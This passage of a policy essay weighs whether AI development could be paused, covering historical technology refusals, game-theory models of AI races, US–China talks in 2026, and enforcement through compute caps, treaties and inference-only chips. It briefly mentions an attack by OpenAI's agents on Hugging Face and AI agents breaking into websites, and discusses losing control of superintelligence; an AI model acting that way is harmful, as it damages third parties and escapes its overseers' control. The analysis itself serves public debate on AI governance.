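| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments in a field that later produced major medicines | Nobody by law; biologists worldwide by request | Colleagues, journals and funders | About seven months, then guidelines | None known during the halt; one known early breach of the guidelines | Few laboratories, shared funders and a clear way to resume |
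| Biological weapons | A weapon of doubtful military use | Members of the convention | No inspections | Since 1975 | A vast secret Soviet programme | Other members had little need of the weapons, but nobody could catch a determined cheat |
| Heritable gene editing | Some disease prevention and possible enhancement | Doctors and scientists, under national laws and professional norms | Ethics boards, clinics and courts | Since the 1990s in some countries | He Jiankui's three children | Strong disapproval and little extra medical benefit |
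| Gain-of-function research | Some knowledge about possible pandemics | Applicants for new US federal funding | Officials reviewed proposals | 2014–17; a new funding ban since July 2026 | Disputed | The government controlled the money, but only its own |
| Nuclear power | Cheaper or cleaner electricity | Builders in particular countries | Licences and inspections of large, visible sites | Decades, with some reversals | No secret power stations | Public fear and costly regulation; other countries carried on |
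| Mirror life | A scientific first with few known uses | Applicants for US federal funding; others only by request | Written declarations and audits in the United States | Since the warning of December 2024 | None known | Untested, because nobody can make it yet |

### Do the cases prove too little?

These collections come from searches for restraint, so they can't show how often people refuse a valuable technology. AI Impacts, for example, found its candidates by brainstorming, searching the literature and asking around. Maas argues that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that governments built, while weapons that were never built get little mention in the records, if any. He is probably right, but we can't assume that two biases of unknown size cancel out, so nobody knows the true rate.

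Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and most ended without a bomb. That is a far better record than we would expect if every country had to seize every advantage. But several governments gave up their programmes while a nuclear-armed ally protected them, and the world has nuclear weapons anyway. The record shows that individual countries often refuse a technology, which is not enough for people who fear that a single AI system could do global harm. Korzekwa raises this problem too. Building half as many reactors would partly satisfy someone worried about nuclear waste, but building half as many uncontrollable superintelligences might be no safer at all.

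A more serious difficulty is that companies may have had little extra profit to gain in these cases. Geoengineering may be worth trillions to the world, but no company could charge the world for it. Most of the health benefits of nuclear power go to people who breathe cleaner air, and vaccine makers might not have earned much more by finishing two months earlier. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to support strict rules than they did with nuclear power.

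Grace answers part of this by arguing that a system that would probably destroy its builders is worth nothing to them, however profitable it seems, so no deep economic force pushes them to build it. This is right, but companies act on what they believe a system is worth. As she acknowledges, they may be committed to a mistaken belief, or may accept a later risk for success now.

Several of the halts were short, which matters a lot if the goal is to give up AI permanently but hardly at all if the goal is a pause. The scientists of 1974 wanted time to work out safeguards, and they resumed work once they had some. The gain-of-function pause is a less flattering example, since officials expected to need less than a year and took more than three. Neither case shows that people would keep to a ten-year halt while rivals could profit by breaking it.

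Cost helps explain why some of the other technologies were abandoned. Maas himself says that nuclear-powered aircraft were dropped because of both expense and concern about risk. He also lists the American military's decision in the early 1990s to end a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and put the money into more practical computing. That decision doesn't show that the military considered thinking machines too dangerous. But cost and choice are hard to separate when a government chooses rules that raise the cost. American nuclear power became expensive partly because voters and regulators wanted more safety than builders would otherwise have provided, and lack of practice then kept it expensive.

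### What is left, and how AI compares

Recombinant DNA is still a valid example of a pause. The work was extremely valuable, the scientists had a real choice, and they stopped before anybody had been hurt. Biological weapons and heritable gene editing are still valid examples of long refusals, although a large secret programme developed the weapons anyway, a single team went ahead with the gene editing, and both technologies offered less than AI does. Nuclear power shows that voters in at least some countries can refuse, for decades, something worth billions a year. Gain-of-function research is weaker evidence, because only one funder stopped paying for it. Mirror life can't count as a success yet, because scientists don't know how to make what they have given up.

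These cases show that people do sometimes refuse valuable technology. But none combines huge profits for whoever builds the technology, refusal by every country able to build it, and a halt lasting many years. Stopping all AI development would therefore have no close precedent. That doesn't make it impossible, but history alone gives little reason to expect it to be easy.

AI does share some helpful features with these cases. Only a few companies can currently train frontier models, just as only a few laboratories could do the experiments that Berg's group wanted to postpone. Some of the people who understand the work best are raising the alarm, as they did with recombinant DNA and mirror life. If training continues to need very large facilities, governments may be able to monitor them as they do reactors, although Korzekwa warns that a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating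 a search engine. Accidents also shape opinion for a long time. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face could have a similar effect.

In 2022, Maas named three factors that had helped people give up a technology but were weak or missing for AI: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public aversion. The public has since become much more uneasy, at least in the United States, where almost two-thirds of adults say AI is developing too fast. The other two factors are still weak or missing, because several rival companies build frontier models and sell each one while they work on the next.

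A ban on superintelligence alone would be closer to these precedents than a ban on all AI. Its supporters could keep today's chatbots and medical tools, as biologists hope to keep mirror-image medicines without creating mirror bacteria. They would face the same dispute over where to draw the line. They would also find it harder to persuade people, because hardly anybody expects to profit from mirror bacteria, whereas the heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to be enormously useful if people can control it. The biologists who had hoped to create mirror life gave it up after concluding from their own analysis that it was too dangerous, but Amodei has studied the dangers of AI for years and still believes that people can build it safely.

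## Does competition between companies and countries rule out stopping?

People who doubt that anyone can stop AI explain the lack of a close precedent by saying that if one company or country stops, the others won't. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds.

### The argument as a game

Two developers, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. The numbers have no units and only show how much each side likes each outcome.

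People who say that competition rules out a stop usually have something like the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Suppose each side gets 4 if it races while the other slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down while the other races. Each side then gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each side still gains by breaking it.

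So far the game leaves out the danger. Suppose that a disaster could follow whenever anyone races, that it would hit both sides, and that each side counts this risk as a loss of 2. Your payoffs then change as follows:

| Your choice | No shared danger, other side slows | No shared danger, other side races | Shared loss of 2, other side slows | Shared loss of 2, other side races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
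| Slow down | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the other side slows down, you now do better by slowing down too. If it races, you still do better by racing, because the disaster threatens you either way and you may as well have the advantage. Both outcomes are stable because neither side gains by changing course alone. Political scientists call this a trust dilemma.

Let *p* be the probability that the other side slows down. On average you get 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, by slowing down and 2*p* by racing, so slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half. More generally, for a shared loss of size *L*, slowing down is better when *p* is more than 1/*L*. If the loss is 4, *p* only has to be more than 25 per cent. If the loss is 1 or less, slowing down is never better, however much you trust the other side, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

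A lot therefore depends on how dangerous each side thinks AI is. A loss of 2 could represent a 10 per cent chance of a disaster with a value of −20. A government that put the chance at 4 per cent would subtract only 0.8 and would race whatever its rival did. If the more worried government knew this, it would expect to be the only one slowing down, so it would race too. Two governments could trust each other's word completely and still race because they disagreed about the risk.

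*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model. The winner gains a large advantage, and the prospect of coming second makes waiting so unattractive that players deploy AI early "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The last column of the table shows a simple version of this result. If you are sure the other side will race, you suffer the shared loss whatever you do, so its size doesn't affect your choice. The two sides need less trust when the danger is greater, but they always need some.

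Another solution for companies in one country is for the government to punish whoever races. In the game without the shared danger, a fine of 2 for racing cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and leaves two racers with 0 each. Slowing down is then better whatever the other company does. A shared loss of the same size is less effective because it also falls on the company that slowed down. American law could therefore remove the pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic put on each other, if Congress and the president wanted it to. Competition between countries is harder to solve because no government has authority over both the United States and China.

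### How rivals cut corners

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

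Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much a team can gain by being careless. If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, but if it is small, a mediocre team can win by skimping on precautions.

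Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. In the two-team case, halving the enmity would remove the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67 per cent if each learns both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without letting the runner-up overtake it, so it is careful only when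 it has a big advantage.

Extra competitors usually increase the danger too, but they can make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, the formulas give a chance of disaster of about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When skill matters less, with *μ* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 56 to 72 per cent.

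The result about information concerns teams learning how capable their rivals are, whereas the parties to an agreement need to know whether their rivals are keeping to it. An inspector might be able to confirm that a company has not started a forbidden training run without revealing how good its researchers are, so the result doesn't necessarily count against letting inspectors into laboratories. The teams also have no option of not building AI, so the model can't be used to judge whether they could call off the race, though they would have a reason to want to.

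### The case for staying ahead of China

Many Americans who want to continue AI development think that hostility towards China's government is justified. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) collects statements of this view before criticising it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence to give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't". Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US acquire AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

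The argument for racing is that whoever builds superintelligence first may be able to dictate terms to everybody else. China has no free elections or independent courts to restrain the people who would control superintelligence there. On this view, if somebody is going to have that much power, it should be a democracy, even if the race is dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how strong the case for building superintelligence can be for a country deciding alone. In it, the United States believes that if it built superintelligence, it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control. The United States will then build superintelligence, because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome to a 20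 per cent chance. A government can reason this way even if it accepts everything the critics say about the danger.

A lead may also make it easier to be cautious. In the 2013 model, a leader who knows it is far ahead takes more precautions than one with a rival close behind. That supports Amodei's combination of slower progress at home and tighter limits on chips for China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a more immediate reason to keep the lead. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

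How much caution the lead allows depends on its size, which is hard to measure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own system of chips. Both could be right, because a country can be far behind in making chips and much closer in model quality, especially if it can buy or rent chips made abroad. Anyone who proposes to give up some of the lead for safety should say which lead they mean, because a lead of several years in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models.

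### Is there a race, and is it worth winning?

Some critics doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a chapter on the subject. He argues that claims of a race go beyond the evidence about what China's government is trying to do, and that such claims can help start one.

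China competes in AI, but people disagree about its goal. In July 2026 President Xi promoted open-source AI and cooperation with developing countries, saying that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That sounds more like a plan to spread AI widely than one to secretly seek military dominance. But a speech to an international conference is weak evidence of what a government is doing in private, and China's goal may have changed as the models improved.

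Katzke and Futerman made a similar distinction about the United States in 2024, when most policymakers wanted a general technological lead and few wanted a race to superintelligence. The distinction has since become harder to express in Washington, because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

Their own objection applies whether or not China is racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They then argue that these assumptions make the race too dangerous to be worth winning.

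A race could lead to war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before it was finished. If China is racing, it already understands what is at stake, and a project so large is unlikely to stay secret. China might hold off if it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could be careful without risking defeat. Chinese espionage would either erase the American lead or, if it failed, give China more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

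A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. AI would probably give a country a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, before other countries could catch up, and that would leave researchers little time to work out new methods of control.

Winning could also damage the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. I think this danger counts most against the democratic case for the race, because it would remain even if the engineers did everything right.

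Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back whenever the chance that the other will also hold back is more than one in nine. They infer that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

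They chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, and the conclusion depends on the assumptions they borrowed. If AI instead gives its owners a gradual advantage, there is less reason to expect a preventive war or a sudden loss of control, and racing looks more attractive. They also concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. They argue for an agreement not to build superintelligence, which would leave most other AI development alone.

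The argument also requires leaders to see the danger. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". A president who believes that will expect racing to do only a little harm, and may see the race as a prisoner's dilemma rather than the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

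The two governments have at least started to talk. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

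The channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on what counts as serious. These arrangements would not limit what either country may build.

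On 10 November Bessent said that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese experts ran similar tests and got similarly alarming results, their governments' estimates of the danger might move closer together. That could make a race less likely, because in the game a disagreement about the danger can be enough to cause one.

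Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

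Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites. Trump told the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. The United States was therefore the better-documented obstacle to a joint slowdown that month. But Xi did not offer to slow down either, and his general statement about human control commits China to very little.

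Chinese suspicion is also an obstacle. The Global Times had already described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold China back. A call for restraint might understandably look like a Cold War tactic in Beijing when it appears in the same essay as a call for tighter limits on China's chips. Americans who favour the limits can reply that a longer lead would let their own companies go more slowly. But if Chinese officials believe the United States wants a slowdown only on terms that keep it ahead, they have little reason to expect American restraint to last, and so less reason to slow down themselves.

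McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two governments can agree on at present. Their leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Even if McGuire is right, a slowdown may still be possible, because neither government has yet proposed one to the other and been refused.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

In the game with a shared loss of 2, a country that slows down while its rival races gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get by racing. This argument against stopping unilaterally could be wrong in two ways.

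A second racer might make the disaster more likely. Suppose the shared loss is 2 when one country races but 3.5 when both do, because each cuts corners to stay ahead of the other. If your rival is certain to race, you would then get −1.5 by racing and −1 by slowing down, so slowing down would be better even if you did it alone. The 2013 model gives some reason to expect a second racer to add risk, since extra teams usually do so in that model.

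Your choice might also change your rival's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so racing is not in its own interest. Suppose the other side has a 30 per cent chance of slowing down if you race and a 60 per cent chance if it sees you slow down first. With the shared loss of 2, racing gives you 0.6 on average and slowing down gives you 1.4. If the chance stays at 30 per cent whatever you do, slowing down gives you only 0.2. Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards is a bet that a country's example would influence its rival, with a plan to resume if it didn't. A country with a comfortable lead risks less by pausing, and less still if the pause is short.

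The fear that authoritarian states would take the lead has much less force against a joint stop, since China would be stopping too, but China might cheat. Suppose that, in Katzke and Futerman's example, an agreement cut the chance that China would build superintelligence from 20 to 5 per cent. That is less than the 10 per cent chance that the United States would lose control of its own superintelligence, so the United States would be safer holding back, even if it cared only about itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the example, an agreement would only have to bring the chance of a secret Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, and whether it could do that depends on what inspectors can detect.

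## Could a halt be enforced?

An agreement to halt AI development would achieve little unless each side could detect cheating by the other, which depends on what inspectors can look for. Ideas for better algorithms are hard to track because they can be emailed across borders. But a frontier model also needs a huge number of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make and which fill large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. Most proposals for a halt therefore try to control the chips and the computation they do, known as compute.

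### Why proposals aim at chips

William Fithian, one of the Berkeley researchers behind the ten-year proposal, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A modern AI chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts even without cooling, about as much as 80,000 American homes. The data centre, Stargate in Texas, is larger than Central Park. Anyone secretly breaking a halt would have to run a data centre on this scale for months while pretending to use it for another purpose.

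The chips are also very hard to make. Semiconductor production can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip, then a manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, prints billions of transistors onto a silicon wafer. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI, names three wafer suppliers and puts the price of a printing machine at $200 million.

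Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Fithian, Barry Eichengreen and Wesley Holliday describe this bottleneck in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss.

Manufacturers must then join the printed chip to very fast "high-bandwidth" memory, in a step called advanced packaging. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Limits on packaging and high-bandwidth memory would therefore fall mostly on AI, while limits on all advanced logic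 chips would also affect phones and laptops.

China has come closest to building the whole chip supply chain in one country, but Fithian says it can make only the second-best type of printing machine and still needs foreign components. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. For now, a few governments could restrict the supply of new chips to everybody. They may not keep that power, because a country that loses access to foreign machines has more reason to build its own.

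### A cap on training computation

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, proposed an indefinite hard cap on the total computation used to train any one model. The cap would be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding two numbers. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and he thinks this number may separate AI that competes with people from AI that surpasses them.

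Computation is useful to a regulator because it depends on how many chips a company has and how long it runs them. Aguirre puts the speed of an older Nvidia chip at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a company gets a third of that in practice, 10,000 chips will reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months, while 1,000 chips will need more than three years. An inspector who can count chips can work out the largest model a company could have trained without reading its code.

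Aguirre would also limit how fast a model may run. He estimates that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second are enough to process text as fast as people do. A model running 100 times faster than a person could do more than three months of reading in a day, so its users might be unable to supervise it even if it were no cleverer than they are.

He wants governments to set the limits nationally and internationally and verify them through hardware security features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one such scheme, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which combines a chip register with caps and licences built into the chips. If a company went over its allowance, the regulator could refuse to renew the licence and the chips would stop working. This would be quicker than taking the company to court, but it would do little against a government that had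 learned to disable this mechanism.

A cap of 10²⁵ has also become harder to adopt since Aguirre wrote. Even at the older chip's speed, 100,000 chips running for four months would do ten times as much computation as GPT-4 needed. Governments that adopted the cap today would have to exempt models like Astra or withdraw them from people who already use them.

### A treaty against superintelligence

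In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely. The United States and China would lead it. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime based on the draft:

1. States ban training runs above a set amount of computation.
2. They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
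3. Monitoring devices verify that the chips are not doing forbidden training, and guard against tampering.
4. States track chip production closely, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
5. They restrict research that would undermine the other rules, such as work on more capable general-purpose models or on spreading a training run across many sites.

The MIRI draft puts the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, and its rules on clusters apply to anything more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each state would verify that the others were complying. Members could answer a serious breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or disabling the facilities. The draft includes this last resort because a fine would not deter a country that expects superintelligence to make it dominant, but a mistaken accusation could then start a war.

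People could keep using existing models, since the regime assumes that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If somebody built a dangerous one, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that authorities may need to restrict post-training, the further training a model gets after pretraining, separately. The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to assume that limits on new training would be enough.

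### Chips that run models but can't train them

The October 2026 working paper proposes a "hardwired pause". It assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips. Governments would register the old chips, check that nobody is training on them, and phase them out as the new ones arrive. Scientists who need to train models could do so on declared projects in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

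The design relies on a difference between training and inference. To answer a question, a chip passes the input forward through the model once for each piece of the answer. To train the model, it must also work backwards from each error and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. An inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for training. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the weights of one approved model into the circuits. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and another of the paper's co-authors, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that such chips could not be used to develop more advanced AI, even if somebody stole or smuggled them.

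Chips with a single built-in model already exist. Few companies want them because developers replace their best models so often. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect a pause to make these chips more attractive, since the approved models would stay current for years.

Once the old chips were gone, inspectors could concentrate on the factories. *We need a hardware moratorium now* also favours controlling hardware, on the grounds that no laboratory can secure its model weights against the most capable states and that leaked weights cannot be recalled. Eichengreen and his co-authors rely largely on self-interest to deter cheating. The two countries would be dealing with each other year after year, and a country that cheated could lose more from the agreement's collapse than it had gained. This works only if the other side discovers the cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

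### The chips that already exist

A ban on new training chips would leave millions of old ones in use. Fithian replies that their owners have left long paper trails, because a business that spends $10 million on computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips.

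If the world has 20 million suitable chips, a census that missed a tenth of a per cent would leave 20,000 unaccounted for, a fifth of the number Fithian gives for Astra. A country that had secretly collected all of them would need 20 to 30 months to match Astra with today's methods, and longer to surpass it. But if the census missed 5 per cent, a million chips would be unaccounted for and a cheat could advance quickly. American tax records can't locate chips in China, so an accurate count there would need Chinese cooperation, good intelligence or both.

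Inspectors would then have to verify that the registered chips were only running models. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, any one of three measures could be enough if it were strict. Inspectors could recompute a data centre's outputs to confirm that they came from the declared model and carried nothing else. They could demand proof that declared work used nearly all of the chips' capacity. Or they could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes to interrupt any hidden training. According to the post, no known prototype met the standard for any of the three.

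AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, as a cruder measure, the government could require companies to devote all their computing power to inference for outside customers. It recommends this only as a stopgap, until measures that would let training resume are in place.

### Better algorithms

A more serious problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the amount needed fell by half every year, it would fall about a thousandfold in ten years. A model that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 100, and inspectors would lose their main advantage. If the amount fell by half only every three years, the same model would still need about 10,000 chips after ten years, which would be much easier to find.

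*Is a pause enforceable*, which summarises the paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that any pause may eventually break down, when training runs become too small to police. On this view, people who say a pause depends only on political will and people who say nobody can stop technology could both be right, at different times. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept part of this, but say a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

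This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. The logic is sound, but research is much harder to police than chips. Inspectors can count the chips that large experiments need, but a mathematician can work on a promising idea with very little equipment.

Growth in hardware creates a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a verified pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, in which both sides comply but their computing power keeps growing. A secret training run that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about six months once a country had twice as many chips, so its rival would have half as long to notice and respond. This is a strong objection to a treaty that lets countries keep adding chips able to train, even in monitored buildings, but a weaker one to the hardwired pause, because most of the new chips would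 be useless for cheating.

Where governments set the limit also affects how much warning they get. *AI breakout time* points out that today's models already help researchers build the next ones. The closer the permitted models are to a dangerous level, the less time anyone who cheats needs to reach it. A lower limit is therefore safer, but it also means giving up more useful systems.

### What counts as training?

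A limit on training made more sense when a model's ability depended mostly on the size of its pretraining run. Developers now also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem. Ord says in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on how developers use this extra computation. A company may use it to answer customers, or inside the laboratory as part of a more complex training programme. In the second case, a rule that counted only pretraining would miss much of the computation that made the model more capable.

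Inference can also speed up research. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes automated researchers that design new architectures and improve training methods, and says that more inference capacity would let more of them work at once. Inference-only chips wouldn't prevent this, because they could run an approved model that devises better algorithms. But ChinaTalk also says that such a system needs training compute to run the experiments it proposes. The pause would therefore slow the research, while untested ideas accumulated. Some of those ideas might work as soon as someone obtained chips that could train models.

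A definition that closes these gaps will also cover harmless work. Regulators could count post-training towards the cap, or approve only models that are poor at AI research, but such models might also be worse at ordinary programming. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These exemptions are sensible, but somebody would have to decide case by case whether a system was still narrow. No single number can replace that judgement, so any lasting halt would need a regulator with the power to revise the limit.

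### What it would cost the industry

On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, AMD's 4 per cent and Intel's 6 per cent. Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11 per cent. Analysts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) said companies could keep selling access to current models during a pause. One of them, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, expected no "material slowdown" in growth.

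Those prices reflect one day's talk of a slowdown, and a ten-year halt would put much more money at stake than a fall of 3 per cent implies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports Jensen Huang's estimate that Nvidia will sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip families through 2027. If investors are paying for models that don't exist yet, a government that forbids those models will destroy a lot of wealth, however well the existing ones sell.

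The hardwired design would hurt the industry less than a ban on AI chips, because manufacturers would still have something to sell. Krueger claims that the design would not wreck the American economy. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that the developers of the approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Those developers would then have a financial reason to prolong the pause after it was no longer needed.

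### "An exhaustive surveillance state"

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but thought a blunter measure was now necessary because the companies had blocked those rules for years. Max Hodak, who cofounded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, said on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

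OpenAI raised the same worry in 2023, when it said that stopping superintelligence might require a global surveillance regime. The usual reply is that governments would monitor buildings rather than people. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that states could identify and monitor the relevant facilities with minimal impact on consumer hardware. This is convincing for the largest training runs. Inspectors who visit a few hundred data centres and chip factories need to know almost nothing about anyone's private life, and countries already accept inspections of nuclear plants.

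The reply is weaker for the MIRI draft. Universities, hospitals and quite small companies can own more than 16 H100s, which they would have to hand over to monitored sites. Limits on research go further, because a government enforcing them must know what scientists are working on and perhaps what they publish or tell their colleagues. Joy accepted something like this in 2000, when he wrote that people would lose some privacy under relinquishment. If algorithms improve, inspectors will also have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

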